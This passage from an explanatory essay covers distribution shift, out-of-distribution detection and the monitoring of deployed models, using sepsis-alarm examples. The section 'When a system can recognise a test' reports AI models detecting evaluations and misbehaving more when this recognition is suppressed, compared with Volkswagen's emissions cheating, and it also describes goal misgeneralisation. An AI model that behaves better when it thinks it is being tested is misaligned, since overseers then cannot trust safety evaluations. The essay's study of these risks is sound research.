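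A cruder safeguard is to use a simpler model. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out when this helps. Suppose a model has a straight-line part that holds at both hospitals, plus a more complicated adjustment *g* learned at the old one. At the new hospital, the correct adjustment is only *a* × *g*. Leaving the adjustment out produces a squared error of *a*²*g*², and keeping it produces (1 − *a*)²*g*², so the simpler model is better whenever *a* is below one half. If the adjustment adds 10 points to a patient's risk at the old hospital but should add only 4 at the new one, the model that keeps it is off by 6 points and the model without it is off by 4.

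This resembles the choice between long and short memory, since both depend on how much of what was learned will still apply. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, the simpler model offers no protection if the linear part changes. A linear model can rely on the scanner's mark as easily as a complicated one.

### A skilled agent that misses the coin

A model that relies on a shortcut usually becomes worse at its task after a shift. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that instead kept its skills but used them for the wrong purpose. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. It received a reward for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

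The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards could not have trained the agent to do one instead of the other. When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small percentage of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

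They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, where "goal" means the result that the agent's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the agent has anything like a human intention. The failure matters because good performance can hide it. Someone who monitored how often the character fell into a pit or met a monster would see no change after the coin moved. Only checking whether the character reached the coin would reveal the problem, and during training there was no reason to think the two checks could give different results.

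### When a system can recognise a test

All of this assumes that a system given the same inputs behaves the same way in a test as in use. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which more tests of the same kind would not have revealed.

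Suppose an AI system does something harmful in 5% of the tasks it does not recognise as tests, and never in tasks it takes for tests. It recognises 80% of the test tasks and mistakes 10% of the real ones for tests. Testers will measure a rate of 0.2 × 5%, or 1%, while the rate in use will be 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%. With 10,000 test tasks, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, so the estimate looks precise even though the rate in use is more than four times as high. The test tasks are not a representative sample, even if the testers copied them from real ones in every respect they could think of.

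Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks than on ordinary chats.

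Recognising a test does no harm unless the system behaves differently as a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was, although suppressing internal activity can also disturb a model in other ways. Both sets of results are more than a year old, and more capable models are probably better at recognising tests.

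Testers can make tests more realistic or sample from real use. Sampling from real use gives them representative cases, but some of the failures they count will already have affected someone.

### How far the comparison with people goes

People and models both do worse as conditions become less familiar. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), both became less accurate as images became more distorted, though models usually beat people on the least distorted ones. On moderately distorted images, people's mistakes overlapped more with other people's than with models'. A doctor who finds an X-ray easy therefore has only limited reason to think it was easy for the model too.

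The comparison with people is weaker when it comes to learning from a change. In the urn experiments, people revised their estimates after every ball, though often too little. Many deployed models keep the same settings until someone retrains them, so they treat the same input in the same way however often the answer turns out wrong. Language models are a partial exception, because they can use information about a change that a user includes in the prompt.

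A learned system can also make the same error in many places at once. A shopkeeper who misjudges the market loses one shop, and the shopkeeper across the road may have judged it better. When hundreds of hospitals use the same sepsis model, a new virus can make it unreliable in all of them in the same week. But once one hospital discovers the fault, a single correction can fix the model everywhere, which is rarely possible with people.

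The engineer can also walk over to the machine and look at the cutting tool, whereas a sepsis model receives only the readings its developers chose. If none of those readings distinguishes the new virus from sepsis, the hospital will need other information to discover that the relation has changed.

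## Whether a learned system can tell that it is outside its training conditions

A hospital that uses the sepsis model might want a warning when a single patient's readings are unlike any in the training records, when this month's patients differ as a group from the patients in those records, or when the model is making more mistakes than it used to. Each of these can happen without the others. One patient with strange readings doesn't mean the hospital's intake has changed, and the intake can change harmlessly, for example if more young and healthy people come in. The model can also become less accurate while the readings look the same as before.

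*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package for such warnings. It distinguishes testing whether one observation looks unusual compared with a reference sample from testing whether a whole stream still behaves as if it came from the same regime. Detecting a fall in accuracy is harder than either because it requires *labels*, the right answers for each case. Readings arrive immediately, but the diagnosis needed as a label may take days or never come.

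### A change that no test on the inputs can detect

Suppose a monitor sees only patients' readings and raises an alarm after certain sequences of readings. The probability of an alarm is the total probability of those sequences. If the relation between readings and sepsis changes but the distribution of readings stays the same, each sequence is as probable as before, and so is an alarm. A monitor that raises a false alarm 5% of the time before the change will therefore still raise an alarm 5% of the time after it, whichever sequences its designers chose.

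Giving the monitor access to the model's predictions, its confidence or its internal activity makes no difference. The model computes all of these from the readings, so their distribution doesn't change either.

For example, suppose the model flags the 20% of patients who have a fever and a fast pulse. Sepsis is present in 60% of the flagged patients and 5% of the rest, so the model is correct for about 88% of patients. Then a new virus spreads while bacterial infections decline. The same share of patients have a fever and a fast pulse, but only 20% of them have sepsis. The model is now correct for 80% of patients, and this drop can't be detected from the readings.

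Few real changes leave the inputs exactly as they were. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, the share of patients with a sepsis alert more than doubled. But a change that affects the inputs only slightly gives little evidence per patient, so even the best detector will take a long time to find it.

### Why unlabelled data don't reveal accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even complete knowledge of the readings and diagnoses at the old hospital, and of the readings at the new one, is not enough to calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy at the new hospital. The calculation also needs an assumption that fixes how probable sepsis is there, given each set of readings. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also write down the best possible model for the new hospital,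 so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best predictor.

The sepsis alarm from the previous section illustrates the difficulty. It flagged 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, and 5% of patients had sepsis, so it flagged 13.5% of all patients and was wrong about 10.5% of them. At a new hospital it flags 24%. Suppose for simplicity that the only reading is one that can be high or low, and that the alarm flags the high ones. Two explanations fit:

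- **Label shift.** Sepsis has become more common, and patients with and without it have the same readings as before. The share with sepsis must then be 20%, and the alarm is wrong about 12% of patients.
- **Covariate shift.** High readings have become more common, and a high reading means what it did before. The alarm is then wrong about 18% of patients.

The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so any method that relies on them alone and estimates the error rate correctly in one case will get it wrong in the other. But about 67% of flagged patients have sepsis under label shift and 30% under covariate shift, so labels from diagnosing 20 flagged patients would identify the type of shift correctly more than nine times in ten.

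Garg and colleagues nevertheless proposed a method that often works, *average thresholded confidence*:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases that it did not train on, from the old setting. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed.
3. Count how many unlabelled cases in the new setting exceed the same level. If 80% do, estimate the accuracy there as 80%.

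On a range of image and text collections, with shifts such as blurred pictures and new subgroups, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This result is useful for shifts of those kinds, but in the virus example the confidence scores would not change, so the method would still estimate 88%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts.

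### Scores for one unusual input

*Out-of-distribution detection* means deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Most methods give each input a score and flag the input if its score passes a threshold. The user can set the threshold so that the method mistakenly flags, say, 5% of inputs from the training distribution.

One common score is the model's confidence. A model that sorts pictures into cats and dogs produces a number *z* for each class and turns these into probabilities:

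probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The score is the largest probability the model gives to any class. If the model's raw outputs are 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", it gives "cat" a probability of 98%. The probabilities of "cat" and "dog" must add up to one, with nothing left for "neither", so a picture of an aeroplane can also score 98%.

Another kind of score uses distance. Inside the model, each picture becomes a list of numbers called *features*. If *f* is the list for a new picture, μ the average list for a class, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features usually vary together, then the squared *Mahalanobis distance* is

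(*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ).

The score is the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by the usual variation makes a difference of three units count for more in a feature that normally varies by one unit than in one that varies by ten.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither confidence nor feature distance measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that the model can't clearly assign the input to one of its training classes, and a large distance means that the input's features are unusual.

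In one demonstration, a model trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so it represented the two almost identically. The distance score performed barely better than chance, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.537 (chance is 0.5).

Another test covered 14 larger image models, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the confidence-based scores also accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar ones. The scores rejected some familiar pictures too. A photograph that contains several objects has several right answers, so the model's confidence is low even though the photograph comes from the training distribution.

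The language test used BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the same kind of threshold, the scores accepted more than 95% of examples from one unfamiliar collection, SNLI, and more than 92% from another, QNLI. Random scores would accept 95%. The SNLI result is less worrying because SNLI poses the same task in different material, which a model may handle well. The QNLI task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, which the model had not learned to do. BART is small and old by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how well such scores would work on the newest language models.

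### Attempts to repair the scores

Li and colleagues tested several popular remedies. Training a model to be unsure about a collection of unusual pictures improved detection on most tests, but reduced accuracy on familiar objects in altered pictures by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class helped only when its training examples resembled the ones that came later. For example, a model trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

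Measuring the uncertainty in a model's parameters does not solve the problem either, because this uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. Larger models did better, but even with the largest model's features, a classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures could not separate the two completely.

A system that models only familiar inputs and flags the improbable ones cannot tell which of those are more likely under abnormal conditions. Suppose a hospital takes a reading that averages 0 in normal patients and 2 in abnormal ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Readings of 2 and −2 are equally improbable for a normal patient, so the system treats them alike. But a reading of 2 is about seven times as probable in an abnormal patient as in a normal one, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times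 as probable in a normal patient as in an abnormal one. To distinguish the two cases, the hospital has to know something about abnormal patients' readings.

The criticism is convincing if the goal is to detect every kind of unfamiliar input, but it matters less if the goal is only to avoid mistakes. The success of average thresholded confidence suggests that a model's confidence often carries information about its accuracy, even where it is a poor guide to which distribution an input came from.

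### When detection can be learned

Theorists have asked whether any method could do better. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a detector that trains only on normal inputs and must then detect abnormal ones of an unknown kind. They call detection *learnable* if, for every permitted distribution, adding training data brings the detector's expected loss arbitrarily close to the lowest that its type of model could achieve.

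If every distribution is permitted, detection is not learnable, because normal and abnormal cases can overlap. Suppose 10% of normal patients and 50% of abnormal ones have readings in the same range. Flagging that range makes fewer errors than accepting it only if more than one patient in six is abnormal. The training data contain no abnormal patients, so a system cannot learn from them which policy is better.

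Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap between normal and abnormal inputs, detection is learnable for standard neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital readings meet that condition in principle, but learnability guarantees success only as the training data grow without limit. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024), a journal version, extends the theory to the performance measures that experimenters commonly use.

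*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removed the restriction to particular types of model and found that a system still cannot always learn to detect abnormal readings, even when they do not overlap with normal ones. Any finite set of normal readings leaves gaps, and abnormal readings might lie in them. If the recorded normal heart rates are 70, 71 and 72, those records alone do not rule out an abnormal condition that produces exactly 71.5.

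A system can learn to detect abnormal cases if they are guaranteed to differ from normal ones by a known minimum amount. Suppose the hospital knows that every abnormal heart rate is more than five beats away from every normal one. It can accept a patient whose heart rate is within five beats of one in the records and flag everyone else. This rule never accepts an abnormal patient, and its false alarms become rarer as records are added. The number of records needed depends on how widely normal heart rates vary, so the hospital can state it in advance only if it knows a limit on that variation. Garov and Chaudhuri found similar positive results for smoothly varying distributions that do not overlap.

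They think detection "works reasonably well in practice", perhaps because real data and standard tests have such convenient properties. This is compatible with the failures that Li and colleagues found, since dogs resemble cats much more than most test collections resemble each other. In both cases a detector depends on a fact about how abnormal inputs differ from normal ones, and the training data alone cannot supply that fact. This dependence on a fact is close to Norton's view of induction.

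### Most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of patients are abnormal, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of normal patients. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 95 of the 100 abnormal ones and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

The detectors that Li and colleagues tested would do worse. At the same false-alarm rate, the confidence scores caught fewer than 40% of unfamiliar pictures on average, so fewer than 8% of the alarms would be correct. For half of the better detector's alarms to be correct, the hospital would have to reduce false alarms to just under 1% of normal patients.

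Staff may stop checking alarms if they learn that five in six are false, but the share of patients flagged can still be good evidence that the intake has changed. If the share of abnormal patients rises from 1% to 20%, the share flagged rises from about 6% to 23%, and about 83% of the alarms are then correct.

### Testing a batch of inputs

An influential early study of changes in whole batches was by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. They wanted to know whether new, unlabelled images came from the same distribution as the old ones. Comparing thousands of pixels directly works badly, so they first used a model to compress each image. The version that worked best had these steps:

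1. Run old images that the model did not train on, and the new images, through the model, and record the probability it gives to each of ten classes.
2. For each class, compare the old and new probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
3. Raise an alarm if any of the ten tests gives a *p*-value below 0.05/10. Dividing by ten keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

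They applied artificial changes, such as noise, rotation and missing classes, to two collections of small images. The table shows how often the method detected them:

| Size of change | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The experiments used simple pictures, and the researchers designed the changes themselves, so the percentages won't apply to a hospital. Small changes will still take far more data to detect there than large ones.

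A detected change may be harmless, and with enough data a test will find differences that don't matter. When Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on objects seen from one side and tested it on the same objects seen from the other, the method detected a change, but the model remained accurate. The method also detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes lean slightly differently.

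In one study, researchers needed labels to judge whether a change had made a model less accurate. They trained a second model to tell old images from new ones, picked out the images that looked most distinctively new, and checked the first model's answers on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The method fails if the change doesn't affect the images, because then none of them look distinctively new.

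### Monitoring a stream by betting

A hospital that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day has a better than even chance of a false alarm within two weeks. *Conformal martingales* control the risk over the whole period of use by treating the monitor as a gambler in a fair game:

1. Give each new patient a score for strangeness, such as the distance score.
2. Rank the score among all the scores so far. The *conformal p-value* is roughly the share of scores at least as high, with ties broken at random.
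3. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it after each patient by a number that depends on the *p*-value, for example 0.5/√*p*. A *p*-value of 0.04 multiplies wealth by 2.5, and a *p*-value of 1 halves it.
4. Raise an alarm when wealth reaches 100.

If the patients are exchangeable, their *p*-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average multiplier is then exactly 1, so the gambler cannot profit on average. The probability that wealth *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%, however many patients arrive. After a break, strange scores become common and wealth can grow quickly. Six *p*-values of 0.04 in a row would turn 1 into 244.

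One weakness of this simple version is that a long stable period delays the alarm, as it did for the straight rule. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that it is best not to bet before a shift, and that any constant bet loses wealth in the meantime. With the multiplier above, wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per patient, so after 100 normal patients the gambler has only a few billionths of the starting wealth. Resetting low wealth to its starting value, as CUSUM does with its total, removes the delay but gives up the lifetime guarantee, because false alarms then eventually occur.

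The other weakness is that ranking each patient against all earlier ones can make evidence of a change fade. Suppose 1,000 normal patients have arrived, and every later patient is stranger than all of them. The first of these later patients has a *p*-value of about 0.001. After 1,000 more, half the comparison group consists of strange patients, so new *p*-values lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes a remedy that compares each patient with a fixed set of old records and subtracts a penalty because that set is only a sample.

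Exchangeability is also a strict standard of normality. Hospitals see more chest infections every winter, so a monitor that assumes patients are exchangeable will eventually report the change of season as a break. The report would be correct, since the stream of patients is not exchangeable, but the model may still perform well because it was trained on data from several winters.

### Betting on the model's mistakes

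If the hospital has labels, it can monitor accuracy directly. *WATCH* (2025) develops weighted conformal martingales for deployed AI systems and compares them with earlier betting methods by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas that had the same purpose.

A simple bet on errors shows how such methods work. Suppose the hospital tolerates an error rate of 10%. After each patient whose diagnosis it learns, it multiplies wealth by

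1 + 2 × (*e* − 0.10),

where *e* is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. A mistake multiplies wealth by 2.8, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. As long as the chance of a mistake never exceeds 10%, wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is again at most 1%. If the error rate jumps to 30% when wealth is at 1, an alarm takes about 30 labelled patients. A rise to 12% would need smaller bets and far more patients.

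This method can detect the virus that left the readings unchanged, which no monitor of inputs could. It also does not raise an alarm over harmless changes such as a new mix of ages. But the labels must come from a random sample of patients. If doctors follow up only the patients whom the model flags, they will never count the ones it missed. If they check one patient in twenty, they need 600 patients to get 30 labels, and the alarm comes even later if each diagnosis takes two weeks.

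The methods differ in the labels they need from the new setting and in what they guarantee:

| Method | Question | New labels | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or distance score | Is this input unusual? | None | Limits the share of normal inputs flagged |
| Two-sample test | Has this batch changed? | None | Limits the chance of a false alarm in each test |
| Conformal martingale on inputs | Has the stream changed? | None | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm |
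| Average thresholded confidence | How accurate is the model now? | None | None without assumptions about the shift |
| Betting on errors | Is the error rate above a limit? | A random sample | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm |

Every guarantee in the table concerns false alarms. None ensures that a method will detect a given change in time, since that depends on the size of the change and whether it affects what the method measures.

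### Predicting only where every candidate agrees

A system can decline to answer whenever its training data do not determine the answer, instead of trying to detect a shift. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) worked out when this gives a guarantee for each prediction. The learner starts with a class of possible rules and keeps all those that fit the training data. It predicts only where all the remaining rules agree and otherwise abstains.

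Suppose the true rule is that patients have a condition exactly when one blood reading exceeds some threshold. In the records, the highest reading without the condition is 2.0, and the lowest with it is 2.6. Every threshold between those values fits the records. The learner can safely predict "no" up to 2.0 and "yes" from 2.6, and it abstains in between. At a new hospital where half the patients fall in between, it will abstain half the time but make no mistakes. This holds even if the new hospital's readings do not overlap with the old ones at all.

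Balcan and colleagues also limit how often the learner has to abstain. With enough training data, the share of new cases on which it can predict is at least

1 − Θε − δ.

Here ε and δ are small numbers that shrink as the training data grow. The *disagreement coefficient* Θ measures the size of the region of disagreement in the new setting, relative to how far the candidate rules differ in the old one. If old readings are spread evenly, Θ is 2 for a new hospital just like the old one, and 10 for one whose patients are five times as concentrated near the threshold. If ε and δ are both 1%, the learner could predict for at least 97% of patients at the first hospital and 89% at the second.

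The guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and that the same rule holds in both places. The second assumption excludes concept shift. If the virus moves the true threshold to 3.0, the learner will confidently give the wrong answer for every patient between 2.6 and 3.0.

The first assumption makes it hard to choose a class of rules. A small class may not contain the true rule, while a large one may contain rules that fit the records but disagree with each other nearly everywhere else. In the extreme case, the class contains a grue-like rule for every possible departure from the record, and the learner can predict only for patients it has already seen. Balcan and colleagues partly relax the assumption by keeping every rule with a low error rate on the training data, not just those with no errors, but the prediction is then guaranteed only to match those rules. They also don't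 show how to apply the method efficiently to neural networks, which limits its use for most current systems.

### Recognising abnormality from within

Goodman and Salow's inspector could not tell that her machine had just changed because she would have had the same evidence if it hadn't. The virus example is a statistical version of the same problem, but it lasts longer. The inspector will eventually count many bad parts, whereas a monitor that receives only readings can run for years without any evidence of the change.

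But their argument applies only where the evidence is the same in both situations. Many abnormal conditions alter the readings, and a system can recognise these conditions without outside help, at least if the readings differ enough from normal ones. Whether a system can recognise other abnormal conditions depends on what we count as part of the system. A model that receives only readings cannot recognise a pure concept shift, but a hospital that also records diagnoses can do so after some patients have received wrong predictions.

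The absence of an alarm is evidence that conditions have not changed only if a change would have affected the monitor's readings. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that conditions have changed this month, and its monitor raises no alarm. If the change would have triggered an alarm 95% of the time, and false alarms occur 5% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If the change would not have affected the readings, the chance stays at 5%. The hospital can find out which changes its monitor would detect by running altered records through it, but only for changes that somebody has thought of.
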